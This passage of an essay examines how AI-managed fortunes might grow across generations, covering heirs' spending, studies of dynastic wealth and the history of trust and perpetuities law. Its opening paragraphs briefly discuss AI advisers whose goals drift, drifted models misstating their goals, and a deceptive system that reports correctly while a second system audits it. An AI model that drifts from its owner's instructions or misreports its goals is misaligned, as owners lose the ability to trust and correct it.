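Critics replied that leaders often serve the institutions they run more than they direct them. An AI adviser might tell a citizen that the government needs drastic reform but refuse to help with it, because the government supervises the AI. Owners who take time to consider the advice might also fall behind rivals who let their systems decide everything in seconds. These are reasons to doubt that owners would act on a warning in time, but they do not explain why an honest adviser would not give one.

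Advice should work best when the world has changed, because the system can tell the woman that farmland is going wild by itself or that her votes have become worthless. It would help much less if she has changed, because when the system tells her that she no longer seems to care about the reserve, she might agree and order the yacht.

A system that has drifted may not notice, so it may not warn the woman. But when Arike and colleagues asked models to state their goals after a run, the models that had drifted most were also the most likely to state the wrong goal. She could therefore ask her system every year what the money is for and compare the answer with her original instruction. A deliberately deceptive system could still give the right answer, so she should also have a separate system check the accounts against the instruction.

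## What heirs do with accumulated wealth

When the woman with $1 million dies, her fortune may pass to a daughter who wants to spend it. Most great fortunes have shrunk within a few generations, as heirs spent them, divided them, gave them away, paid tax on them or invested them badly. AI systems could prevent some of these losses, and very high returns could exceed the rest. A fortune that would once have shrunk might then keep growing under heirs who never chose its purpose.

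### How a fortune shrinks between generations

Suppose a family's fortune earns 7 percent a year after inflation, and the family spends 3 percent of it each year. Every thirty years the owner dies, the government takes 40 percent in tax, and two children share the rest. Losing 40 percent once in thirty years has the same effect as losing 1.7 percent every year (−ln 0.6 ÷ 30), and dividing the fortune in two has the same effect as losing 2.3 percent a year (ln 2 ÷ 30). Each heir's share therefore grows at

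7 − 3 − 1.7 − 2.3 = 0 percent a year.

With these numbers, $10 million grows to about $33 million in thirty years. After the tax of $13 million, each of the two children gets about $10 million, as much as their parent started with. But if average incomes rise by 2 percent a year, each child is only about 55 percent as rich relative to other people as the parent was, even though nobody in the family has been foolish with the money.

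This dissipation leaves the heirs level only because the return happens to match it.

| | 7% return | 9% return | 30% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss to spending, tax and division | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Yearly growth of each heir's share | 0% | 2% | 23% |
| Heir's fortune compared with the parent's, after 30 years | the same | 1.8 times | about 1,000 times |

At a 30 percent return, the owner would need about 2,000 children, instead of two, to reduce each one's share to the original sum. If the family spent 15 percent a year, as the saving formula recommends for an owner with δ = 0 and η = 2, each of two heirs would still get 27 times what the parent started with.

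### What happened to America's richest families

Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inherited wealth tends to concentrate because the return on investments exceeds the economy's growth rate. Arnott, Bernstein and Wu replied in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (2015) that the rich dissipate their wealth too quickly for this to happen. They followed the 297 families on the first Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans, published in 1982. By 2014, only 69 of those families still had a member on the list, and newcomers held 61 percent of its wealth.

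Among the very richest people on the lists, those who had made their own money lost about a quarter of their share of the list's total wealth over twenty-five years. The second generation lost half of its share in twenty-four years, and the third lost half in eleven. Older fortunes fared no better. In 1918, the Rockefellers' wealth was nearly two million times the average American's yearly output. In 2014, David Rockefeller, the only member of the family still on the list, had about 51,000 times that output, or 97 percent less.

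But a family can drop off the list without losing its fortune. It took $75 million to get onto the list in 1982 and about $1.5 billion in 2014, so a family that had turned $75 million into $1 billion would have disappeared from it. Zheng (2021) points out that researchers usually cannot see what happens to families' wealth after they drop off, so Arnott and colleagues had to guess. In their most likely case, they gave each departing family the average return of the families that lost ground that year and ignored it afterwards. They estimate that the 1982 fortunes grew about six-fold on average by 2014, more slowly than the market.

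Gifts to charity also count as erosion, along with taxes and spending. Someone who gives a fortune to hospitals drops off the list just as someone who gambles it away does, so turnover on the list does not show how much of the money was wasted.

The turnover is well established. The economist Gomez finds that fewer than 10 percent of the households on the 1983 list were still there in 2017. But it has been slowing. Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, treated parents, spouses and children as one dynasty, so that Steve Jobs's fortune did not appear to vanish when his wife inherited it. The correlation between a dynasty's rank and its rank five years later rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010, and fewer new families reached the top 50 and top 100. Higher returns for the richest families could explain this,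 but so could improvements in Forbes's research.

### How quickly ordinary heirs spend

Scandinavian governments keep records of nearly everyone's wealth, so researchers there can follow ordinary heirs. *How Do Inheritances Shape Wealth Inequality?* (Nekoei and Seim, 2021) studied 1.46 million Swedes who had lost a parent. It compared people whose parent died between 2000 and 2004 with similar people whose parent died between 2008 and 2012. Because the exact year of a death is largely a matter of chance, the second group shows how the first group's wealth would have changed without an inheritance.

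The average heir received about 58,000 kronor, or $6,700, and had spent half of it after seven years. If they had invested it like the rest of their wealth and left it alone, it would have doubled. About 70 percent of what they drew from the inheritance each year went on extra consumption, including cars, and the rest made up for working less.

Heirs in the top 5 percent, ranked either by their own wealth or by the size of the inheritance, kept the original sum almost intact. Rich and poor heirs alike used between 13 and 16 percent of their inheritance's value each year, but the rich heirs earned enough on their investments to cover it. Most of the others kept more of their money in bank accounts and had to draw down the inheritance itself.

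Druedahl and Martinello (2022), in *Long-Run Saving Dynamics*, found similar behaviour in Denmark, where only a third of a large inheritance remained after nine years. To rule out heirs who had seen the money coming and spent it early, they studied 6,286 people whose parents had died suddenly, in accidents or from unexpected heart attacks. These heirs ran down their cash quickly but kept houses and shares for longer.

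Neither study is a good guide to billionaires. The Danish one leaves out the richest 1 percent, and the top 5 percent of Swedes includes many people who are only comfortably off. The Swedish heirs also inherited during years of unusually high returns, and a fortune earning ordinary returns is unlikely to support spending of 13 percent a year for long. But the result matters for an AI-managed fund because it suggests that an heir can keep a fortune without any self-restraint if the investments do well enough.

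### Index funds and AI advisers

Arnott and colleagues list poor investment decisions and high fees among their ten causes of decline. An heir can now avoid much of both with an index fund, which charges low fees and buys every share in a market rather than trying to pick the best ones. If a family had put $100 million into the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in 1982 and spent every dividend, it would have spent more than $400 million by 2014 and still had $1.8 billion. Its wealth would have grown eighteen-fold, compared with about six-fold for the average family on the first Forbes list. The comparison leaves out tax and covers one of the best periods for shares in history, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of these families would have done better with an index fund.

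Trammell and Patel expect that once AI systems do the investing, everyone with the same budget for advice will get equally good advice. Arnott and colleagues blame the decline of dynasties mainly on heirs who lack the founder's rare talent for business. With an AI adviser, an heir without that talent could invest as well as the founder. If better investing raises the return from 7 to 9 percent, each heir's share grows about six-fold over three generations instead of staying flat, as the table shows.

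Good advice does not stop an heir from spending, though, and the Swedish evidence suggests that heirs with higher returns consume most of the gain. Families that all get good advice may also still earn different returns. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, and most people cannot buy shares in these firms. If private firms grow fastest, an index fund would protect a family from its own mistakes but would not let it keep up with richer families. A commenter on the essay raises Millidge's objection that human owners as a group could still lose ground to AI systems.

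### Families that lose the fortune but stay ahead

Studies that follow families for centuries seem to contradict the rapid decline on the Forbes lists. *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) compares the typical earnings and property of people with each surname in Florence's 1427 tax survey with the 2011 tax records of Florentines with the same surnames. Descendants of families at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5 percent more than descendants of families at the 10th percentile. For property, the gap was about 12 percent. People were also more likely to be lawyers, bankers, doctors, pharmacists or goldsmiths if people with their surname had done the same work six centuries earlier.

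Barone and Mocetti estimate that the elasticity of earnings is 0.04, meaning that families whose ancestors earned 10 percent more in 1427 now earn about 0.4 percent more. This link is small, but it is surprisingly large for one that has lasted about twenty generations. To leave that much at a steady rate, each generation would have to pass on about 85 percent of its advantage. If each passed on half, the elasticity would now be about one millionth. They matched families by surname, which does not prove descent, and had to estimate the earnings of 1427 from people's occupations. But the link got slightly stronger when they gave more weight to rare surnames, which are better evidence of a family connection.

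Clark and Cummins (2015), in *Intergenerational wealth mobility in England, 1858-2012*, also found slow decline. They traced 18,869 people with rare surnames and compared their wealth at death. Families' wealth was still correlated five generations apart. An earlier version, *Intergenerational mobility in England, 1858-2012*, puts the underlying elasticity at 0.70 to 0.75 per generation.

Some economists reject this use of surnames. One objection to Clark's work, according to Barone and Mocetti, is that distinctive surnames belong to particular social or ethnic groups, so the method may measure how slowly those groups become alike instead of how slowly individual families rise and fall. The Florence study is less open to this objection because it uses both common and rare surnames, all from one city. Other researchers have tested some of Clark's predictions and found little support for them.

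A family can lose a great fortune quickly even if its status declines slowly. If the elasticity is 0.72 and a family has 1,000 times the average wealth, its children would have about 145 times the average (1,000 raised to the power 0.72), its grandchildren 36 times, and the fifth generation of descendants about 4 times. The family would lose 96 percent of its relative wealth in two generations and soon disappear from any list of the richest people, but its descendants would still be well off a century and a half later. This calculation assumes that the same elasticity holds for enormous fortunes, which the English data cannot establish.

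Families can also pass on things heirs can't sell, such as education, useful friends and a place in a profession. These help descendants earn money again after someone wastes the inheritance. But they don't create the woman's nature reserve, because a great-grandchild with a good job and a slightly larger house has inherited these advantages but not the fund that was supposed to buy the land.

### When heirs can no longer earn the money back

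Young people now save from their wages, so each generation can build wealth even if it inherits nothing. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which Trammell and Patel published in December 2025, describes how this second chance disappears once machines can do all the work and capital is abundant. Nearly all income then comes from owning assets, so a child's eventual wealth depends on how much the parents have for each child and how much of it they pass on.

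New businesses would no longer break up old wealth in the same way either. Many of the newcomers on the Forbes lists were founders who overtook established families. If AI systems start the new companies, the profits would go to whoever already owns those systems.

Trammell and Patel conclude that, unless governments step in, only heirs who splurge would still limit how long a family fortune lasts and how large it grows relative to others. They also think a family that splurged could essentially never recover. This depends on what counts as recovery. An heir who spends 90 percent of a fortune and then reinvests everything at a 30 percent return regains the original sum in about eight years. But if other families reinvested all along, the heir's share of the world's wealth stays at a tenth of what it was. An heir who spends everything has nothing left to reinvest, so recovers neither the sum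 nor the share.

Families that foresee this have a strong reason to stop their heirs from splurging. Trammell and Patel expect more investment in "commitment technology", meaning ways for people to bind themselves or their descendants to a plan. Where the law allows, some family trusts already prevent descendants from spending their inheritance quickly. AI agents may also be easier to commit to a fixed policy than people are.

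They predict that most of the wealth will end up with people who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of investment risk, and are most willing and able to bind themselves and their heirs to go on doing so. The right amount of risk, in their view, is close to the amount given by the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose a bet pays even money and wins 60 percent of the time. Staking everything on each round gives the highest expected wealth, but a single loss wipes the gambler out. Under the Kelly rule, the gambler stakes 20 percent of current wealth each time, which gives the fastest growth in the long run. Large families would not end up with most of the wealth, since each extra child makes every heir's share smaller.

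### What economists dispute

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise the share of income that goes to owners of capital, perhaps to 60 or 70 percent, but calls a share of 100 percent a knife-edge case. Either machines must replace human labour perfectly in every task, or capital must keep growing without limit relative to labour. Capital can grow that way only if returns stay high enough to reward saving, however much capital people have already built. A shortage of land or energy could prevent that, and so could rapid progress, because each new generation of AI makes the last one obsolete and investors need a higher return to make up for the loss.

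If Albrecht is right, the children of a spendthrift could still save from their wages. This is a good reply to the claim that no family could ever recover, but it is much less reassuring about very large fortunes. Someone with a decent wage could rebuild a comfortable sum, but has little chance of catching an heir who starts with $498 billion and keeps reinvesting it. Trammell and Patel have since clarified that people might still work in their scenario, and wages could even be very high. They are concerned that those wages would be small compared with the income from capital.

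In the interview with Patel, Alex Imas gave another reason to expect wages to matter. People may keep paying extra for a human's involvement, for example when a doctor delivers a diagnosis that a machine has made. In one experiment by Imas and colleagues, people offered more for an art print if a person rather than an AI had made it. They offered much less for the human-made print when there were 500 copies, but the number of copies didn't affect their offers for the AI print. Imas said economists lack the data to tell how many jobs have this kind of value. Without that data, nobody can say whether heirs will be able to earn back what their parents spent.

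### How heirs inherit a rule against spending

Suppose sixteen families each start with $1 million and earn a 5 percent return. In every generation, half of the remaining families have an heir who spends everything, and the other half reinvest everything. After three generations, or ninety years, two fortunes are left, each worth about $81 million. Together they hold ten times as much as all sixteen families had at the start. All the surviving wealth belongs to families that never spent any, even though fourteen of the sixteen had an heir who spent everything.

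The Swedish records show a mild version of the same sorting. Inheritances at first make wealth more equal, because even a small one is large compared with what a poorer heir already has. *Inheritance and wealth inequality* also finds this, and finds that heirs' later behaviour weakens the effect. Nekoei and Seim find that the effect reverses within about a decade, because by then most heirs have used up much of their inheritance, while wealthy heirs still have theirs.

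Parents can strengthen the sorting on purpose. A mother may leave control of the family company to the child who saves, or put the money in a trust that forbids anyone to spend the capital. Either choice helps preserve the rule against spending along with the fortune, but the reason for the rule is easier to forget. She was saving for medical research or a nature reserve, and her daughter may remember this, but her grandson may know only that the family never spends its capital. He can sincerely believe that he is looking after the money for his children, who will believe the same about theirs. Her instruction to spend later has then become an instruction to keep growing the money, although nobody decided to change it.

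An AI system would still have the original instruction in its records after sixty years, so it could tell the grandson about the reserve. Few families could rely on a human adviser to do that. But if the grandson is now its principal and asks it to carry on as before, an intent-aligned system would probably do so. If the founder had locked the system into reinvesting, it would carry on even if the grandson objected.

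Heirs who own their money outright can start spending it at any time, so a single heir can end a long period of saving. If each heir has a 30 percent chance of spending everything, a fortune passed down a single line has about a 17 percent chance of surviving five heirs, and it is certain to be spent eventually. Longer lives would delay this by making inheritance less frequent.

Dividing a fortune between children can help the rule survive. Suppose each heir who keeps the money leaves it to two children, and each child independently has a 30 percent chance of spending everything. There is then an 82 percent chance that at least one branch of the family keeps saving forever, because each saver has an average of 1.4 children who also save. The rule is certain to die out only if each heir is at least as likely to spend as to save. Real siblings tend to resemble each other, so these odds are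 only illustrative. Even so, an owner who hopes that some descendant will eventually spend the money cannot assume that every branch will.

Heirs who are free to spend therefore provide protection against permanent deferral, but that protection weakens as returns rise, which is when it would matter most. At higher returns, the few who keep saving hold a larger share of the total wealth, and families have more reason to take the choice away from their heirs.

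### Whether a spendthrift heir ruins the plan

Whether an heir's spending fulfills the owner's plan depends on what the owner asked for. The woman told her system to keep the money until she or her daughter wanted it. If the daughter inherits it and buys a yacht, the money has reached one of the people it was for. If the woman had told the system to save for a nature reserve, the same yacht would mean permanent deferral, since the money would never serve its purpose. Many inheritances carry no such purpose. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that around half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so an heir who spends that half isn't going against anyone's plan.

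Arnott and colleagues see dissipation as the way great wealth returns to society, through spending, taxes and gifts. They are partly right, since a party, a hospital and a public school are all human uses of a fortune, whatever the founder would have thought of them. But losses from bad investments and high fees only move the money to another owner, who may never spend it either.

Heirs who spend their fortunes do not use up the capital behind them. If an heir sells $10 million of shares to buy a yacht, the heir gets the yacht and someone else, probably a person who is still saving, gets the shares. Spendthrift heirs therefore put some wealth to human use in their own lifetimes, but they also shift ownership of the economy towards people who spend less. If wages no longer matter, their children will also be worse off, because they will inherit less and have little other income.

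Heirs who spend a steady share each year avoid much of this problem. At a 7 percent return, the family that spends 3 percent gets some use of its money in every generation, and each heir still inherits as much as the parent did. The family lives well but does not buy the reserve. If the woman wants both, she could have her executor buy the land when she dies and leave her daughter the rest without conditions.

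## Laws that limit private trusts and accumulation

An owner who does not trust her heirs with money can leave it to trustees and forbid anyone to spend it. English law, and the legal systems that grew out of it, have limited such orders for more than three centuries. The limits ensured that within about a hundred years some living person would own the money outright and be free to spend it, but they rarely made anyone spend it. Since the 1980s, many legislatures have loosened or removed the limits.

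### Peter Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, the son of a Swiss banker, moved to England in 1760 with a legacy of £12,000 and died in 1797 worth about £800,000. The Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010) describes how he left his fortune. His widow got more than £2,000 a year, each daughter got £12,000, and each son got £7,600 on top of earlier gifts. The other £600,000 or so went to trustees, who had to spend all the income on more land.

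The buying was to go on until all his sons, grandsons and grandsons' children had died, counting only those alive or in the womb at his death. There were nine of them, including unborn twins. The trustees would then divide everything between the eldest male descendants of his three sons, so nobody alive in 1797 could receive any of it. If there were no such descendants, the money would help pay off the national debt.

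The fund's projected size alarmed people. At 5 percent for seventy years, it would grow to more than £19 million, and one estimate was £38.4 million. By comparison, the government had borrowed only £500,000 from the Bank of England in 1790.

The family asked the courts to strike down the will. In 1799 Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, called it "unkind" and "illiberal" but upheld it, and the House of Lords agreed in 1805. The law already let an owner leave property so that nobody knew who would finally own it until certain living people had died. The judges reasoned that an owner who could postpone ownership for that long could also have the income saved in the meantime.

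Loughborough could not change the law as a judge, so he took a bill to Parliament within months of his decision. Under the Accumulations Act 1800, an owner who wanted income saved up had to choose one of four periods:

- the owner's own life
- twenty-one years from the owner's death
- the childhood of anyone alive or in the womb at the owner's death
- the childhood of anyone who would have been entitled to the income as an adult

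If an owner ordered a longer period, the courts cut it short and gave the later income to whoever would have received it without that order. Under a twenty-one-year limit, Thellusson's £600,000 could have grown to about £1.7 million at 5 percent interest, but the Act did not apply to him because he died before it passed.

In 1831 Lord Brougham, a later Lord Chancellor, was already joking about how little the estate had grown: "so well have they provided in Chancery for the prevention of an accumulation". The last of the nine died in 1856, and the family went back to court over what "eldest" male descendant meant. When the House of Lords settled the question in 1859, the estate was worth little more than half a million pounds.

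Legal costs, the usual explanation for the shortfall, seem to account for only part of it. By Brougham's figures, the estate first earned nearly £20,000 a year, or about 3.3 percent. At that rate, £600,000 would have grown to about £4.2 million by 1856. The lawsuits produced more than 950 court orders and cost about £150,000. Even if the family had paid all of that at the start, more than £3 million should have been left. Most of the shortfall must have come from poor returns and the cost of running the estates under a court's supervision. Charles Sabine Thellusson, one of the two heirs who finally inherited, soon spent some of the money on a large new house at Brodsworth in Yorkshire.

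### How long ownership can stay undecided

Thellusson's will satisfied the rule against perpetuities, which English judges developed between about 1680 and 1833. The rule concerns when a gift vests, meaning when a definite person owns it with no condition left to meet, even if that person still has to wait for the money.

To apply the rule, a lawyer first finds every gift in the will that depends on something uncertain, such as a birth or someone reaching a certain age. The lawyer then looks for a person alive when the will takes effect whose lifetime can serve as a measure. The uncertainty must end within twenty-one years of that person's death. If it could possibly last longer, the gift is void from the start.

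If the woman with $1 million leaves it in trust for her daughter for life, and then for the daughter's children who reach 21, the gift is valid. All those children will be born before their mother dies, so each will either reach 21 or die within 21 years of her death. (The law makes an allowance for pregnancy.)

If the grandchildren had to reach 25, the gift to them would be void, even for one who was already 24, because a gift to a group fails if it could vest too late for any member. The daughter might have a baby and die a year later, and nobody would know for another 24 years whether that child would qualify.

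Dukeminier and Krier explain in *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* why the judges chose this period. A father knew his living relatives and could judge whether his sons were capable, but he could know nothing about people not yet born. The judges therefore let him control the land during the lives of the relatives he knew. They later added enough time for the next generation to grow up. In practice the rule limits a trust to roughly a hundred years, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

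The judges also applied the rule to events that were never going to happen. They assumed that a seventy-year-old woman could have another child, and that a married man might marry somebody not yet born. Wills failed because of such possibilities even when everyone had behaved predictably.

### How long a trust can keep its income

The rule against perpetuities limits how long ownership can stay undecided, while a rule against accumulation limits how long trustees can save income instead of paying it out. A will can satisfy either rule and break the other. The law professor Robert Sitkoff (2005), in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*, gives an example that fits the woman's family. Trustees may either keep the income or pay it to her daughter for life and then to the daughter's children for their lives. When the daughter and all her children have died, the capital goes to a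 nephew or to his estate.

Ownership is settled soon enough here. The daughter has her interest at once, her children get theirs by the time she dies, and the nephew's right to the capital is certain from the start. But a grandchild born after the woman's death might live to be ninety, and the trustees could hold back income all that time. With the gift to grandchildren who reach 25, ownership could be settled too late, so the gift is void even if the trustees pay out all the income each year.

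In 1849 a Pennsylvania judge feared that a trust like Thellusson's might "draw into its vortex all the property in the state". Several states copied the 1800 Act, and a few passed stricter laws. Where there was no statute, American courts eventually adopted their own rule. A federal appeals court held in 1941 that trustees could accumulate for as long as the rule against perpetuities allowed, a test that Thellusson's will would pass.

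Maine's highest court applied the accumulation rule as late as 1999. A man had left a trust that was to last as long as the law allowed, paying three-quarters of its income to his descendants and reinvesting the rest. The court allowed the payments but struck down the order to reinvest because that order had no proper time limit. The money that was to be reinvested went to his heirs.

### When beneficiaries can end a trust early

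English beneficiaries can also end a trust, whatever its founder wanted, if they are all adults of sound mind, together own the whole fund, and agree to end it. The rule comes from *Saunders v Vautier* (1841). A man had left shares in trust for his great-nephew, with orders to save up the dividends until the great-nephew turned 25. At 21 he asked for everything, and the court gave it to him because nobody else had any claim on the shares.

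So if the woman made an English trust that saved its income for her daughter until the daughter turned 60, the daughter could demand the money on becoming an adult. To prevent this, the woman would have to give a share to somebody who couldn't agree to end the trust early, such as a grandchild not yet born. Thellusson's will had this effect, since nobody knew who the final owners would be until the nine had died. The rule against perpetuities makes *Saunders v Vautier* much more useful because it ensures that all the owners will eventually be people who can be asked to agree. Since 1958, English courts have also been able to consent to a change on behalf of children and the unborn if it would benefit them.

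Most American courts are stricter about ending a trust early. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), a Massachusetts father left his son money in instalments, with the last due at 30. The son asked for the money early and the court refused, although no one else had an interest in it. An American judge will usually keep a trust going if ending it would defeat an important purpose of the person who made it. The daughter would probably have to wait until she was 60.

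### How Britain loosened the limits

Reformers first attacked the absurd results of the rule against perpetuities. From 1947, Pennsylvania's judges waited to see whether a gift vested in time instead of striking it down because it might not. England adopted the same approach in 1964 and let owners choose a fixed period of up to eighty years as an alternative.

The Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 went much further, giving nearly every new English trust a single period of 125 years and letting private trustees save income throughout. Parliament kept an accumulation limit only for charitable trusts, usually twenty-one years, because a charity can last forever and might otherwise never stop saving. If Thellusson made his will today, the trustees could accumulate for more than twice as long as they did. Over 125 years at a steady 5 percent, £600,000 would become about £267 million.

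Dukeminier and Krier suggest that English reformers chose a limit of 125 years because clever lawyers could already make a trust last about that long. A will could tie the trust's duration to the lives of all the living descendants of some past monarch, who were so numerous that at least one was likely to reach a great age.

Scotland never had a rule against perpetuities, though its judges occasionally struck down a private trust as unreasonable. In 1752 they struck down one in which John M'Culloch had locked up his rents for sixty years. His heir complained of being left to starve for the benefit of great-grandchildren. The 1800 Act applied to Scottish money from the start and to Scottish land from 1848, and other statutes restricted gifts of income to people not yet born.

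By 2010 the Scottish Law Commission wanted to abolish these limits. It found them so technical that people broke them by accident, and it doubted that anyone still needed protection from huge landed estates. It still worried that a trust might go on following instructions that no longer made sense, so it proposed letting a court change a private trust's purposes after twenty-five years if circumstances had changed materially. The court would consider what the founder had wanted, whether the beneficiaries agreed, and whether the change was fair to the family. The Scottish Parliament adopted this approach in the Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024.

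Several other places have abolished their limits, including Manitoba in 1983 and Ireland in 2009. South Africa never had either rule and, in the Commission's view, this does not seem to have harmed the country.

### Why American states began to compete

In the United States, a federal tax made very long trusts popular. The government taxes large estates when their owners die. Before 1986, a rich man could avoid some of this tax by leaving his son only the income from a trust, with the capital going to a grandchild. The son never owned the capital, so it wasn't taxed when he died. In 1986 Congress closed this loophole with a generation-skipping transfer tax, set at the top rate of estate tax.

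But Congress let each person put a limited sum into trust free of the new tax, and set no limit on how long the trust could stay exempt, which depended on state law. In a state with the old rule, the exemption would run out after about a century, but in a state without it, a family could use what lawyers call a dynasty trust to avoid the tax for ever.

The exemption was about $1 million at first. A 2025 law set it at $15 million per person for 2026, or $30 million for a couple. The tax rate is 40 percent. If a trust of $15 million earned 5 percent a year for a century and spent nothing, it would grow to nearly $2 billion. If the family paid the 40 percent tax every twenty-five years, about $256 million would remain.

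Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota had dropped the rule against perpetuities before 1986, for reasons that are not entirely clear. Delaware followed in 1995. According to the official summary of its bill, those states had a competitive advantage in attracting trusts. By the end of 2005, twenty-one states allowed trusts that were perpetual or nearly so, and most states do now. Some states set a long fixed limit instead of abolishing the rule. Utah and Wyoming chose 1,000 years, and Florida raised its limit from 360 years to 1,000 in 2022.

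Some plans would fail even in these states. A Texan left property to accumulate for 346 years and then provide a million-dollar trust fund for every American adult. A Texas court held that the trust was not charitable and broke the rule against perpetuities. Sitkoff notes that it would have failed without that rule too, because it had no beneficiaries a court could identify.

The loss of the perpetuities rule probably removed most limits on accumulation as well. Delaware and South Dakota expressly repealed their accumulation limits. In other states, if trustees can save income for as long as ownership can stay undecided, they can save it forever once ownership can stay undecided forever. The Maine decision is evidence against this, but Maine's legislature had only changed how judges applied the old period, without making it longer. Sitkoff also expects that the banks and lawyers who got the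 perpetuities rule repealed could get rid of the accumulation rule too.

### How much trust money moved

Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, measured how much trust business states gained by abolishing the rule against perpetuities. They used the 1985 to 2003 annual reports that banks and trust companies send to federal regulators. They compared the change in trust assets in each state that abolished the rule with the change in states that kept it. This removes the effect of a rising stock market, which raises trust assets in every state. They also adjusted for differences in population, income and other trust laws.

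On average, a state that abolished the rule gained about $6 billion in trust assets, a rise of roughly 20 percent, and its average account grew by $200,000. In Illinois, which changed its law in 1998, the average account went from $1.4 million to nearly $2.5 million in two years. Seventeen states changed their laws in this period, so about $100 billion moved, or a tenth of the trust money in the reports.

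The total is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $11 billion to $200 billion, and adjusting for trends already under way lowers the gain per state to about $4 billion. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach also could not tell new trusts from old ones that had moved, or count how many were perpetual. But the differences between states strongly suggest that the law caused the movement. Nearly all the gain went to states that did not tax the income of outsiders' trusts, while states that taxed it gained nothing noticeable from abolishing the rule.

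States that attracted trusts collected little or no extra tax from them. But local banks and lawyers benefited, and they lobbied for the new laws. A Chicago trust company charged $67,500 a year to look after $10 million. At that rate, an extra $6 billion would bring in about $40 million a year in fees.

### Whether families wanted lower taxes or lasting control

Families who wanted control would object if a later generation spent the money, but families who only wanted to avoid tax would have little reason to. To find out which motive mattered more, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2006), in *Perpetuities or Taxes?*, looked at the years before the 1986 tax. Idaho and Wisconsin already allowed perpetual trusts then, so those states should have had unusually large amounts of trust money if people wanted lasting control for its own sake.

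States that dropped the rule against perpetuities before the federal generation-skipping transfer tax of 1986 did not clearly attract more trust money. Between 1969 and 1984, after allowing for income, Idaho had significantly more trust money per person than only three other states and significantly less than sixteen. Wisconsin did better, but mainly in comparison with states in the South and the Great Plains. South Dakota saw no obvious jump after it dropped the rule in 1983. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff conclude that the tax started the boom in perpetual trusts.

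This is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Idaho and Wisconsin both taxed outsiders' trusts, and in the later period such taxes were enough to keep money away from other states. South Dakota is the only remaining case, and only three years passed between its new law and the federal tax. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff acknowledge both problems.

The English Law Commission surveyed Scottish lawyers and found that clients rarely asked for very long private trusts, although Scots law allowed them. But Scots law at that time restricted both accumulation and gifts of income to the unborn, so a perpetual family trust was much less useful there.

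The law professor Joshua Tate gives more weight to control. He studied the websites on which American lawyers advertise perpetual trusts and found that, besides tax savings, they promise to protect money from descendants' bad judgment and to encourage descendants to work. Advertisements are weak evidence of what customers want, since lawyers may stress these benefits to win over clients who dislike perpetual trusts. The higher exemption now offers a better test, because most families with less than $15 million owe no federal estate tax. If they keep creating perpetual trusts, that tax is unlikely to be the main reason.

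Even a trust set up only to save tax tends to accumulate. One model document from a Delaware trust company lets the trustee pay out all, some or none of the income, and requires the trustee to add the rest to the capital. Money that stays in the trust remains exempt from tax at a beneficiary's death, but anything the beneficiary has received and not spent may be taxed then. Income tax discourages accumulation, because in 2026 a trust reaches the top federal rate of 37 percent at about $16,000 of income, while a single person reaches it at about $640,000. A trustee may still prefer to pay that tax every year to avoid losing 40 percent of the capital later.

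### Whether the dead should control the money

The traditional argument against dead-hand control is that nobody can foresee the distant future well enough. A founder may forbid the sale of a company that later becomes worthless, or provide for a kind of hardship that later disappears. The Scottish Law Commission considers this the main harm of long trusts.

Another argument for limits is fairness, because if one generation ties up its property for ever, later generations can't make the same choice about it. In *Immortality and the Law* (2010), the law professor Ray Madoff argued that American law has given the dead growing power over property at the expense of the living. Dukeminier and Krier regret the loss of the old principle that a founder's control should reach only as far as the founder's knowledge of the family. They think reformers encouraged its loss in 1986 by proposing a flat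 ninety years as an alternative to the traditional period, because legislators then found it easy to choose a larger number.

Defenders of founders' freedom answer that people who set up trusts know the future is uncertain and can plan for it, for example by giving trustees wide discretion, as most modern trust documents do. A trust can also protect descendants from creditors, bad marriages and their own extravagance. The old complaint that trusts keep land off the market is much weaker now, because trustees can usually sell what they hold and reinvest.

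The law professor Jonathan Macey also denies that accumulation trusts concentrate wealth. He argues that a trust would have to earn more than other investments to gain on everyone else, and that trustees have no special talent for that. Sitkoff agrees, adding that fees and income tax slow a trust's growth. The point about costs is good, but the argument leaves out spending. Like the accumulators in Patel's argument, a trust that spends nothing gains on families that earn the same return and spend part of it. Fees and taxes may cancel this advantage at ordinary returns, but only if they take as much as those families spend.

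Dukeminier and Krier would make perpetual trusts easier to change by giving courts more power to remove trustees and to alter or end a trust when circumstances change. This would rarely frustrate founders if they mainly wanted to save tax, but Tate objects that it would often frustrate those who wanted control. The Scottish approach is a reasonable compromise, since it gives the founder's wishes weight without making them decisive. Its weakness is that somebody has to go to court, and a family that is comfortable, or proud of how large the fund has become, may never do so.

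### A fortune with sixteen heirs

Some lawyers think dynasty trusts will disappoint the people who set them up. Turnier and Harrison (2009), in *A Malthusian Analysis of the So-Called Dynasty Trust*, discuss a promoter's example in which $1 million earns 10 percent a year and becomes $13.8 billion in a century. They argue that fees, taxes and inflation will reduce the return while the number of descendants grows.

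If every descendant has two children and a new generation arrives every twenty-five years, the youngest generation will have sixteen people after a century. The table starts with the promoter's 10 percent and subtracts costs one at a time. The rates are only illustrative.

| Yearly growth | Fund after 100 years | Share for each of sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as advertised | $13.8 billion | $861 million |
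| 7%, after inflation of 3% | $868 million | $54 million |
| 4%, after fees and taxes of 3% | $50 million | $3.2 million |
| 1%, after also paying out 3% to the family | $2.7 million | $170,000 |

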